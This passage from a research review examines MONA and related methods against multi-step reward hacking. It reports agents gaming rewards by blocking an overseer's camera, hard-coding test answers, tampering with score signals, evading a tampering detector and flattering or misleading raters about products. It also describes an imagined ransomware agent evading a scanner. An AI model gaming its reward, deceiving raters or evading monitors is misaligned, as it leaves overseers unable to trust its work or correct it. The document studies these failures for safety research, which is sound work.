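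The researchers then varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps over which training counts rewards. With exact approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from positions where the hack took fewer steps and eventually from nearly all starting positions.

An overseer who knows the ideal policy could tell the agent what to do, so the team also added random noise to the approval scores. At the highest level, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as much as the reward for a box. Agents with very noisy approval often failed at a horizon of one and needed to count several steps of actual reward to do the task. They still succeeded without hacking at a range of horizons, which Lindner put at roughly five to 15 steps. More noise raised the lower end of this range but hardly changed the upper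 end, because that depended on how many steps the hack required.

Lindner was surprised by how little the noise mattered, but he also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. Random noise is unlikely to favour every move in a long sequence that sets up a hack, while a consistent mistake by the overseer might.

The agent without approval needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' proposal that the short horizon prevents multi-step hacking, while approval makes the agent competent.

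These results came from value iteration, which calculates the best action for every possible position. The team also trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Ordinary PPO learned to hack in two of three runs and never found the hack in the third. MONA learned the intended behaviour.

MONA might succeed because short-horizon training keeps the agent from ever discovering a hack, or because it stops reinforcing the hack after the agent discovers it. In a further test, the researchers started MONA from a policy that already used the hack, always blocking the camera. Training removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as learning it from scratch. This is good evidence for the second explanation, at least in a small world where approval was exact.

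### Between one step and the whole task

The camera experiment used a version of MONA that lies between its basic form and ordinary RL. For a horizon of h steps, the quantity to maximise is

E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + rᴬ]

with the approval score now covering what follows the last counted step. At h = 1 this is MONA, and when h covers the whole episode it is ordinary RL.

Developers who distrust an overseer can raise h, much as those who distrust a learned critic can raise Schulman and colleagues' λ. A longer horizon reduces the effect of errors in approval, which is why it helped agents with noisy scores. But it also gives the agent an incentive to set up any hack that yields reward within h steps, whereas raising λ only adds noise.

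How far developers can safely extend the horizon depends on the length of the shortest hack. In a variant of the grid with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking. Outside such an experiment, developers do not know how long the shortest hack is, so they have to guess cautiously.

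The rewards in the paper's three-step counterexample show why a longer horizon does not always help. The agent chooses between two paths once and then has no further choices. Lindner gave the rewards roughly as follows:

| Path | Rewards in order | Total after one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

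Only the agent with a horizon of two prefers the lower path. The one-step agent chooses correctly only because the first reward happens to favor the correct choice.

An agent can also stumble into a long hack by luck, if the first moves score well for other reasons and bring it to a point where the rest of the hack fits within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues therefore could not prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks, and Lindner said they found no assumptions they were happy with that would guarantee that it does. They regard stumbling on a hack as much less dangerous than training that searches for one, but this is a judgement about real tasks, and their theorem about incentives does not establish it.

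A reward outside an action's horizon can also affect that action's score indirectly, but only if the horizon h is longer than one step. If h = 2, for example, the first action earns credit for r₂, which depends on the second action, and training selects the second action partly for its effect on r₃. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less harmful than ordinary RL but say that its effects are hard to predict.

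In the camera experiment, a longer horizon may have changed more than how far ahead the agent planned. The definition above counts approval once, at the end of the horizon, but the paper's appendix describes the grid program as adding approval to the reward before planning over several steps. If it did so at every step, longer horizons also counted the same expected reward several times, as summed approval did for the checklist. That would affect the exact horizon at which hacking began, but an agent that plans over the full episode does best by blocking the camera even without approval.

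Developers can change what counts as a step instead of changing h. The paper advises choosing the largest step that overseers can evaluate accurately, as long as the agent cannot do unacceptable damage within it. Lindner gave the example of a research agent that might work for an hour before someone judges its approach, rather than for a day before someone judges the result. For an agent that operates a computer, a co-author of the paper suggested in the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post that a step could contain around a hundred small actions such as clicks. The overseer could also see the immediate result of the step, which would help catch simple mistakes. This is compatible with the theorem, since MONA already leaves the agent an incentive to influence that immediate state.

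Larger steps leave more room for single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers relied on a penalty for long code to discourage this.

### Tests since 2025

The most direct follow-up is by Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, who repackaged the grid experiment and replaced the exact approval scores with learned ones. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether the agent would behave as intended and another to predict whether it would hack, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The best learned version compares with the original PPO results as follows:

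| | Ordinary RL | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from files the original team released, so they confirm the published contrast but don't independently replicate it. Heath did rerun the value-iteration version.

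The last column gives little evidence about safety. The agent neither hacked nor completed the task in about 88% of cases, and as Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. It had less than 0.2% of the original training, and most settings had only one run. More training might teach it the task or bring the hacking back. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work when overseers cannot recognise a hack. The study does show that the original result depended on very good approval scores, which learned scores may not match.

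Readers of the original work also asked whether MONA achieves anything that the overseer could not achieve by choosing the actions directly. An author replied that performance on the real task rose during training in both language-model experiments, even though the agent and the overseer scoring its steps used the same underlying model. This suggests that the agent in the loan experiment improved on its overseer. The coding result is weaker evidence, because only the agent was instructed to program badly. In both experiments, the agent's second step was also trained on feedback that did not require an overseer's judgment, such as whether the code passed its tests.

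Another reader asked for experiments on tasks that the researchers had not chosen for being easy to hack, and they agreed that such experiments were needed. They had tried more realistic settings, but at the time they struggled to get even ordinary multi-step RL to work on language models. A third language-model environment, in which several agents took part in auctions, gave inconclusive results. Lindner considers the lack of realism the main gap, since nobody would build a coding agent the way their experiment did. He expected realistic tests to be much easier with newer models and training methods.

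Filan proposed one such test in Go. Researchers would train a program with MONA, using a strong amateur player's value estimates as approval, and measure how far the program surpassed that amateur. Unlike the camera experiment, this would use an overseer with realistic blind spots and a reward that is hard to fake. It would also show how much a moderate horizon helps. Filan observed that some opening moves discovered by Go programs look wrong at first but make sense to people about ten moves later, in a game of around 200 moves.

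*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) is relevant to MONA's premise, though it does not test the method. It suggests that reward hacking may become more pronounced when agents can spread it over a sequence of actions, but leaves multi-turn training to future work.

Much research on training agents seeks better ways to pass credit back to earlier decisions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that gives each decision a mix of credit for the whole episode and credit for the individual step, depending on how uncertain the model was when it produced that response. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Where developers can trust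 the final reward, MONA would have to match results like these using an overseer's forecasts alone.

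## Approval that is informed by outcomes

MONA's protection depends on keeping later events out of the approval score. But an overseer needs some expectation of the future to judge an action's long-run merit, and the more accurate that expectation is, the more approval behaves like the outcome reward it replaces.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the score, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

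1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer leaves the prediction to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward.
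5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the consequences.
6. The overseer plays out the full trajectory in reality and repeats the calculation that ordinary RL would have made.

In the checklist example, one number captures most of the difference. After a thin checklist, an honest finish scores 0.5, while padding scores 3 from an overseer who doesn't see through it. If p is the probability of padding in the continuation behind the score, the thin checklist gets

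M = 0.9 × [0.5(1 − p) + 3p] = 0.45 + 2.25p

The full checklist gets 0.9 regardless, so myopic training teaches the assistant to write thin checklists as soon as p exceeds 0.2.

An overseer who predicts how they would honestly finish the plan sets p to zero. This is very safe but restrictive, because the overseer has to be able to complete the whole plan. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, so Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. Lindner told Filan that he often recognises that a student's research proposal is a great idea he would not have had himself.

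With a prediction market, p can approach 1 without the overseer knowing. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer can't tell from their bets that the reward would be undeserved, and so approves the summary.

If the overseer finishes the report in a simulator, p is the chance that they would pad it themselves. That chance is low unless the thin checklist leads them to pad the report, so the agent has a reason to write checklists that do. If the agent finishes the report in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary RL. An imperfect simulator gives the agent no reason to exploit real-world features that the simulator lacks, but ordinary RL inside the simulator would have the same advantage. The sixth method is ordinary RL.

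### Approval from a frozen policy

Farquhar and colleagues tested how easily outcomes can influence approval again. In a variant of the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen policy, which training no longer changes. The frozen policy accepted or rejected the loan, and the reward for its decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so the agent's own later decision did not affect the summary's score.

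Multi-step reward hacking returned anyway. The agent quickly learned to write summaries whose tone depended on the applicant's nationality, and the frozen policy responded to the tone. Swapping the nationality changed the decisions.

Two summaries from the original experiment with ordinary RL show how tone can convey the information. The applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the summary mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it listed her as English, the summary included a warning that the same figures left hardly any disposable income. Most readers would be more inclined to reject the application after reading the second summary, so the decision-maker does not need to learn a secret code.

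In the causal diagram, the frozen policy's decision restores the path that MONA had removed:

a → s₁ → simulated decision → rᴬ

This is good evidence that a myopic update is not enough by itself, although it comes from a single task whose reward was designed to favour using nationality. If the reward had favoured fair decisions, the agent would have learned, under the same arrangement, to write summaries that helped the frozen policy decide fairly.

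### Watching first and scoring afterwards

Ngo considered a more natural arrangement, in which the overseer watches the whole trajectory and then scores each action separately. The algorithm passes no credit between steps, but the scores reflect what actually happened. He called this "semi-myopia".

Approval informed by outcomes avoids much of the disadvantage of foresight approval. The overseer can judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone has tried it. Later events may also reveal that a plan was bad. If an agent changes its plan sharply when the overseer starts to pay more attention, the original plan was probably manipulative, and the overseer can go back and lower that plan's rating.

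But the overseer now does the credit assignment that the algorithm would have done. Suppose a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the final state is wonderful. Looking back, the overseer gives every action a high score for contributing to that state, and training reinforces them all. An overseer fooled by the padded report, for example, will look back at the thin checklist and score it at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Ordinary RL would have reinforced the same actions by passing one high reward back from the end.

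Shah had suggested scoring whole trajectories as an answer to Ngo's complaint about cost. He defended approval with the example of a boat in a racing game that learned to go round in circles for points, which a person scoring its actions would not have approved of. This is true, but a person can recognise that behaviour as bad on sight. Watching the whole run does not protect against behaviour that still looks good at the end, which is the kind MONA is meant to prevent. Shah accepted that anyone worried about manipulation over N actions should not wait for N actions before scoring.

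### Manipulation inside a prediction

Ngo also argued that scoring in advance may not help. In his example, an agent has to write a bestselling novel, and an overseer scores each paragraph before the agent writes the next. The agent plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the prediction is detailed enough, it includes the propaganda, which influences the overseer just as the real text would. The overseer then scores the first paragraph a little higher, and training reinforces the agent's manipulative planning.

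The overseer could predict only that propaganda will appear, without working out what it says. Ngo replied that the overseer then cannot know whether the propaganda is part of what would make the book sell. He also thought that predictions too coarse to reproduce manipulation would be too coarse to supervise detailed work. An overseer who wants a rocket has to approve of particular nuts and bolts months before the launch. Since engineering usually depends on finer details than persuasion does, Ngo thought it unlikely that predictions could be detailed enough to guide the rocket's design without also being detailed enough to reproduce the propaganda.

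The rocket example probably overstates how much the overseer has to foresee. An engineer can approve a bolt because it fits an agreed design, without imagining the launch. Farquhar and colleagues would also let the agent explain an action before the overseer scores it, but this gives the agent another way to mislead the overseer within a single step.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the argument does not apply to agents trained to imitate an overseer, because that overseer never has to predict where the agent's actions lead. Ngo accepted this but doubted that imitation could compete with other methods. Turner thought that many nearly independent approval judgements would have to fit together to produce a dangerous policy. Ngo answered that the judgements are not independent, because the overseer judges every action by the same expected result.

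Lindner replied in Filan's interview that a manipulative policy may be optimal under MONA but that training is unlikely to find it. The novel example starts with an agent that already plans to manipulate its overseer, whereas training changes a policy gradually and reinforces only the changes that improve approval.

Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic story in which gradual changes are enough. An AI designed to make chemicals accidentally produces one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and easier to please. The overseer foresees giving a thumbs up later, takes this as a good sign and gives one now. Training then favours slightly stronger versions of the chemical. Lindner agreed that the story works and said that outcome reward was "leaking" into the approval. He thought a forecast still offers some protection, because people are likely to be more sceptical if they learn in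 advance that they will take a drug and then approve of the results than if they have already taken it.

They also worked out how much an overseer has to know for this to happen. Overseers who do not foresee the padding give the thin checklist 0.45. Those who foresee the padding and know it is worthless score it even lower. Overseers who foresee the high score but not that it is undeserved give the checklist 2.7, which causes the harm. Better foresight can therefore make approval less safe until the overseer also understands how the agent will get its result.

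Lindner could not think of a good story in which a person reasoning through a plan would end up in this position, though he agreed that a prediction market might. Filan suggested delegation as another case. If an AI sets up a company to pursue some target, the overseer may not know what the company will do but still be confident that it will reach the target.

### Learning from what worked before

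Outcomes can also influence approval more slowly, through the overseer's experience. In an online exchange about reward engineering, the design of training signals for such agents, a reader asked Christiano why an overseer could not approve an action because it is known to work, even if nobody understands why. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning was too important to exclude, since an overseer who ignored it would train a less capable agent. But he warned that it brings back the risks of judging by results, even if the overseer never sees the outcome of the action under review. The agent may know why an action that seemed to work was actually bad.

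The reader pointed out that people can fool themselves in the same way. Someone might try several methods of protecting a network and judge them with an imperfect attack detector. If one method happens to make the detector miss attacks, the person sees none reported, concludes that the method works, and uses it more.

In the checklist example, suppose the overseer scores checklists in advance but revises the standard score for thin ones after each batch of reports. Padded reports make thin checklists seem worth 2.7, and the overseer moves the score a tenth of the way towards that figure each time. The score rises from 0.45 to 0.68, then 0.88, then 1.06, passing the full checklist's 0.9 after the third batch.

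This is the temporal-difference correction of an ordinary critic, except that a person makes it between batches. MONA's theorem still applies within a batch, because no checklist gets credit from its own report, but the hack returns over several batches. The delay gives people time to ask why thin checklists do so well. It may be long, because myopic training initially makes thin checklists rarer, so the overseer has fewer padded reports to learn from.

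### Step scores for language models

When training language models on step-by-step reasoning, Jonathan Uesato and others (2022) and Hunter Lightman and others (2023) relied on people to label the steps. These labels resemble foresight approval because a person judges the step itself, although a correct step is not always a useful one. Human labels are also expensive, so *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) uses a common alternative, in which a model continues from each step several times and the average final result becomes the step's score.

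For math problems, that average is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls it a soft estimate, as opposed to hard estimates like Gao and colleagues' labels, which are 1 if any continuation succeeds. If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft estimate is 0.375 and the hard one is 1. Hard estimates can greatly overrate weak steps. With eight continuations, a step from which the model succeeds 10% of the time still gets a 1 in 57% of cases, because 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57.

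The soft estimate is a Q-value in all but name. Writing a step simply adds it to the solution, so the action fully determines the next state, and no reward arrives before the final answer. With γ = 1, the Bellman equation reduces to

Q(s,a) = V(s′) = probability of reaching the right answer from s′

and the continuations measure that probability. A process reward model trained on these estimates is therefore a learned critic. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) calls such a network a "process-based q-value model", while *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) treats its output as the value of the state that the step leads to.

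Farquhar and colleagues exclude several automatic methods of this kind from foresight approval because their scores depend on outcomes. *Watch Every Step!* scores the steps of agents acting in an environment by having a fixed model continue from each step, which is essentially the design that failed in the loan task. *ATLaS* (2025) also scores agents' steps by continuing from them, and uses the value estimates to identify the critical steps in a task.

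Scores based on outcomes are fairly safe when the right answer is known, because a wrong answer cannot easily pass for a right one. They can still reward a mistaken step if the model happens to reach the right answer from it, though a human reader might catch the mistake. If the final check is easy to fool, steps that make fooling it easier get high scores, because continuations from those steps pass the check more often.

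How training uses the scores matters as well. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that any policy's advantages work as step rewards, in the sense that maximising their sum still yields the best policy, whereas Q-functions can lead to worse results. The reason is a cancellation like the one in potential-based shaping. If V is the reference policy's value function and γ = 1, each advantage equals r + V(s′) − V(s) on average. Added up over a whole solution, the intermediate values cancel:

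sum of advantages = sum of rewards − V(s₁)

The starting value V(s₁) does not depend on what the trained policy does, so the policy with the highest expected sum of advantages also has the highest expected reward.

If the outcome reward is wrong, the same cancellation brings the hack back. For example, a reference policy might always write a full checklist and finish honestly. Its advantages equal the shifted approval scores of developers who overlook padding, so a thin checklist followed by padding again gets 1.8, while the full checklist and honest finish get 0. Training that sums these advantages therefore teaches the assistant to cheat, even though the reference policy never does. Myopic training on the same advantages teaches the assistant to write the full checklist.

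Outcomes can thus influence a step through its label or through the summing of scores:

| | People judge the step | Continuations score the step |
|---|---|---|
| Each score trains only its own step | MONA with human overseers | MONA with a frozen policy |
| Training sums the scores | Process supervision with human labels | RL on automatic process rewards |

Only the combination in the top left closes both routes, and even there the overseer's experience can slowly let outcomes back in.

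Recent research gives developers further reasons to rely on outcomes. Jia and colleagues prove that if a fixed set of recorded trajectories covers the relevant states and actions well enough, learning from total rewards needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from a reward for every step. They conclude that any performance gap between the two probably comes from the algorithms. Their theorem assumes that the total rewards are correct, so it does not show which kind of feedback is better when an agent can fake the outcome.

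*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) questions the need for separate step scores in GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group average. When several answers share their opening steps, those steps receive the average credit of those answers, much as if the algorithm had scored the steps by sampling continuations from them.

Research on explicit step scores continues. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) proposes a different step reward and compares it with two methods based on continuations. One uses the success rate alone. The other adds a "process advantage", which is how much the step improves a second, reference model's chance of success. If a step raises that chance from 40% to 70%, its process advantage is 0.3.

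### The case for hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that keeping outcomes out of the ratings can itself cause misalignment. They trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see a table listing the prices and eight features of three products. The customer had to ask the chatbot for this information, then bought one product or none.

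The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough gives 0.67.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and judged which of two conversations was better. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer judged the conversations right after making a decision. Under hindsight feedback, it was first told whether the purchase met its requirement.

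The results below are for the shopping task, with Llama-2-7B as the chatbot. DPO trains on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

| Training | Satisfaction rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
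| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | +0.18 |

Customers who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were very satisfied, but they mostly bought the wrong product. In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the options had. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try two versions of another chatbot, based on Llama-3-8B:

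| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buyers counted as regretting their purchase if they chose to return it. Participants liked both chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is convincing evidence about the finished chatbots in an imaginary shop, but less direct evidence about human overseers, because a language model supplied all the training feedback.

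Liang and colleagues' explanation is that immediate ratings depend on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot has just influenced, while ratings made in hindsight depend on a simulated outcome. That outcome comes from a model that can be kept separate from the conversation, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort it, even if the simulation is inaccurate. They also prove that as raters see more of the future, their choices come closer to those of someone who sees all of it. The proof assumes that raters judge what they see by their true preferences, apart from random error.

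That assumption is reasonable in the shop, where the chatbot cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution. Seeing the outcome therefore corrects a mistaken rating, just as opening the box in the maze corrected the critic's overestimate. In the loan task, however, the reward for the final decision was wrong, so basing approval of the summary on that decision carried the error into the summary's approval. Hindsight improves approval when the outcome is harder to corrupt than the forecast, and worsens it otherwise.

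The experiments also differ in what happens after the scored step. The shopping chatbot gives its advice and the customer decides, so the chatbot has no later step of its own to set up. It can steer the customer, but hindsight feedback rewards it only for steering towards a suitable product. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the problem in *RLHS*, like flattery, as single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not address.

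The results also do not show that overseers need hindsight to catch such deception, because Liang and colleagues compared uninformed foresight with informed hindsight and did not test informed foresight. The simulated customers who gave immediate feedback knew only what the chatbot had told them. An overseer with access to the product table could have spotted the false claim about 8K resolution before anyone bought anything.

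For future superhuman systems, Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to use foresight approval and deal with single-step hacking by other means, such as giving overseers better tools. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex, multi-stage processes. Developers could also combine the two approaches by showing overseers only consequences that the agent cannot fake and that do not depend on its later actions.

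## How errors in the overseer's judgement are exploited

Under myopic training, an agent can raise its training signal only through the overseer's score for its current action. Ordinary RL spreads optimization pressure over later outcomes, whereas myopic training applies it to one judgement at a time and reinforces whichever actions the overseer overrates.

### Why the top-scoring action tends to be overrated

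This happens even if the overseer has no bias towards any action. Suppose that the score M(s,a) is the action's true merit, Q(s,a), plus an error that averages zero for every action. Let b be the action with the highest score and a* the action that is really best. Then

E[M(s,b)] ≥ E[M(s,a*)] = Q(s,a*) ≥ E[Q(s,b)]

The first step holds because b has the highest score, the second because the error in the score of a* averages zero, and the last because no action is better than a*. On average, the chosen action's score is therefore at least as high as its merit, and usually higher. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

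The more actions there are to choose from, the more the overseer tends to overrate the top-scoring one. If all the actions are equally good and the overseer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring action is overrated by an average of about 0.6 when there are two actions, 1.5 when there are ten and 3.2 when there are a thousand. If one action is far better than the rest, it usually gets the highest score despite the errors, and the overrating is small.

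Training averages out random noise in the scores, but an error that recurs whenever the action does looks exactly like merit.

### Hard-coded answers

A simple example from MONA's coding experiment is code that lists the expected answer to each test. It passes every test but solves no other cases. MONA does not discourage this, because the whole gain comes in the step that writes the code. Heath likewise notes that a short horizon does not eliminate hacks with an immediate payoff.

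The researchers' penalty of 0.002 per character helps only when the honest solution is shorter than a table of the answers. Suppose a table of ten answers takes 400 characters and so earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. An honest solution of 200 characters scores higher, at 0.6. But if the problem needs 500 characters of honest code, that code earns 0 and the table scores higher.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, but they call this a pragmatic argument, not a guarantee. A reviewer who reads the code will probably notice if it contains a table of answers. But some actions also change the score itself, in which case even careful review may not be enough.

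### Scoring an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can interfere with their own feedback. It gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant might learn to change the user into someone who gives high ratings.

Approval alone does not prevent an agent from learning to tamper with its score. Suppose an agent can either work, which the overseer scores at 1, or press a button, which the overseer scores at 0 but which adds 10 to the score the agent receives. If the agent receives the score for an action after taking it, it gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press the button even under myopic training.

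Decoupled approval changes which action the overseer scores. In each state, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out the first, a, and the overseer scores the second, k, which training then makes more or less likely. In the example, the agent receives these scores:

| | Score for working | Score for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 1 | 0 |
| Agent presses the button | 11 | 10 |
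| Average if the agent tosses a coin | 6 | 5 |

Pressing the button now raises the scores for working and for pressing equally, so working stays ahead by 1, as the overseer intended.

The general proof takes one line. Let c be the amount added to the score, which depends on the state that action a produces. The average policy-gradient update is

E[(M(s,k) + c) ∇ln π(k|s)] = E[M(s,k) ∇ln π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇ln π(k|s)]

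The last term splits into two factors because a and k are independent. Its second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, which is also why a baseline does not affect the average update. This leaves the update the agent would have received without any corruption. Tampering still adds noise, but it no longer favours the action that caused it.

An overseer could get a similar result by scoring every proposed action before the agent carries it out. Uesato and colleagues consider that impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at each step. With decoupling, the overseer can score actions later.

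The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to every action's score in a given state, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own scores in particular. If the button added 10 only to scores for pressing, a coin-tossing agent would see an average of 5 for pressing and 1 for working, and would learn to press. An agent that pressed only one time in twenty would see an average of 0.5 for pressing and would learn to work. This fits their suggestion that decoupling may still help if such actions are rare enough.

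Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer has to judge actions that nobody took and whose effects nobody observed. It doesn't prevent plain misjudgement either. Code that hard-codes its answers gets the same undeserved score whether the agent submits it or only proposes it. Persuasive text is an even harder case, because the overseer has to read it to score it.

### Apples and movable scores

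Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional room where the distance between two blocks encodes the score that the agent receives. The agent can push or throw either block. Moving one corrupts the next score, and moving the other also corrupts all later scores.

In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple is worth 10. The agent has to stand on a sensor to open the door to the large apple. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

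The approval signal makes this a direct test of approval as a value function. The researchers first trained a reference agent on the true rewards, which it received without using the blocks. They then took its learned Q-function and scored each action as

M(s,k) = Q(s,k) − average of Q over all actions in s

These scores are close to advantages, except that the average subtracted from them weights every action equally rather than by the policy's probabilities. Like any baseline, this average leaves the expected update unchanged. Training on these scores used γ = 0. The simulated overseer did not try to detect or punish tampering.

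The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score that the agent saw differed from the true one by more than 10 at any point:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
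| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Untampered reference | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate.

Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered by throwing a block when they came across one on their way to the apples. One agent gathered apples, threw a block when it reached one, and then went back to gathering. The agents did not seek out blocks, because myopic training gave no credit for approaching a block and only reinforced throwing one already within reach. The benefit of decoupling therefore depends on how often the intended route passes an opportunity to tamper.

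The results are averages over only two random seeds, with 5,000 test episodes. For the approval agents, tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between seeds, so the drop from 18% to 6% is probably real. Returns varied by up to 1, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 is uninformative. Tampering rates for ordinary RL varied much more, by 20 points across three seeds.

The approval agents also had a great advantage over the agent trained with ordinary RL, because their overseer had already learned the task from uncorrupted rewards. The experiment assumes that the overseer judges accurately, and tests what happens when the agent can corrupt the delivery of those judgements. It does show that decoupling can work when the proof's assumption about corruption is not met exactly, which Uesato and colleagues say is the case in this world.

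Punishing detected tampering can teach an agent to evade detection. The researchers trained a network to recognise tampering, and it caught every case in a test on a separate agent. They then used it to penalise an agent during training and to end the episode whenever it was more than 50% confident that the agent was tampering. That agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

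Farquhar and colleagues fear the same from more capable systems. They imagine an agent that earns money by sending ransomware and learns to compress the malicious code so that a scanner misses it. They expect that an agent trained with MONA would not learn this trick, since compressing the code would not look useful to an overseer. That seems right if the agent compresses the code in one step and sends it in another. If it does both in one step and the scanner's penalty counts towards that step, the agent is rewarded immediately for evading the scanner.

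Ngo, a co-author of the decoupling paper, doubted that agents would stumble on ways to alter their own training code, because even basic precautions make this difficult. An agent that managed it would probably have intended to. He worried more about cases where people supply the feedback, because there are many ways to manipulate a person and an agent can start with small ones.

### Models that learn to please or mislead raters

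Chatbot training, which rewards each reply for its own rating, supplies the most evidence about fallible raters. If raters like to hear that they are right, a single flattering reply is enough to earn undeserved reward. Researchers call the resulting habit of affirming a user's beliefs, even false ones, sycophancy. Sycophancy is a single-step hack, so MONA does not prevent it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes this episode and earlier research that traced part of the problem to the raters. In a set of human preference data from Anthropic, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

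Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far training amplifies such a tendency. Let r be the reward for a reply, and let g be 1 if the reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Training starts from a base model and maximises reward while penalising departures from that model. A setting β determines how hard it pushes. In the ideal solution, each reply's probability grows in proportion to e^(βr), and the share of agreeing replies changes by

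Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

with both quantities computed on the base model's replies. Sycophancy increases exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing replies are over-represented among those with high rewards. At low β, this reduces to whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Little changes if the base model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because training then has few such replies to amplify.

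At high β, a few extreme scores can outweigh the average. Suppose that half of the base model's replies correct the user and always score 1. The other half agree with the user and score 0, except that one in a hundred is so charming that it scores 10. Agreeing replies then average only 0.1, yet the outcome depends on how hard training pushes:

| β | Share of replies that agree with the false belief |
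|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 50% |
| 0.1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 99% |

Gentle training on the overseer's scores improves the model, but stronger training on the same scores ruins it. Strong optimization depends mostly on the few actions the overseer overrates most, so an overseer who judges well on average can still be a poor training target.

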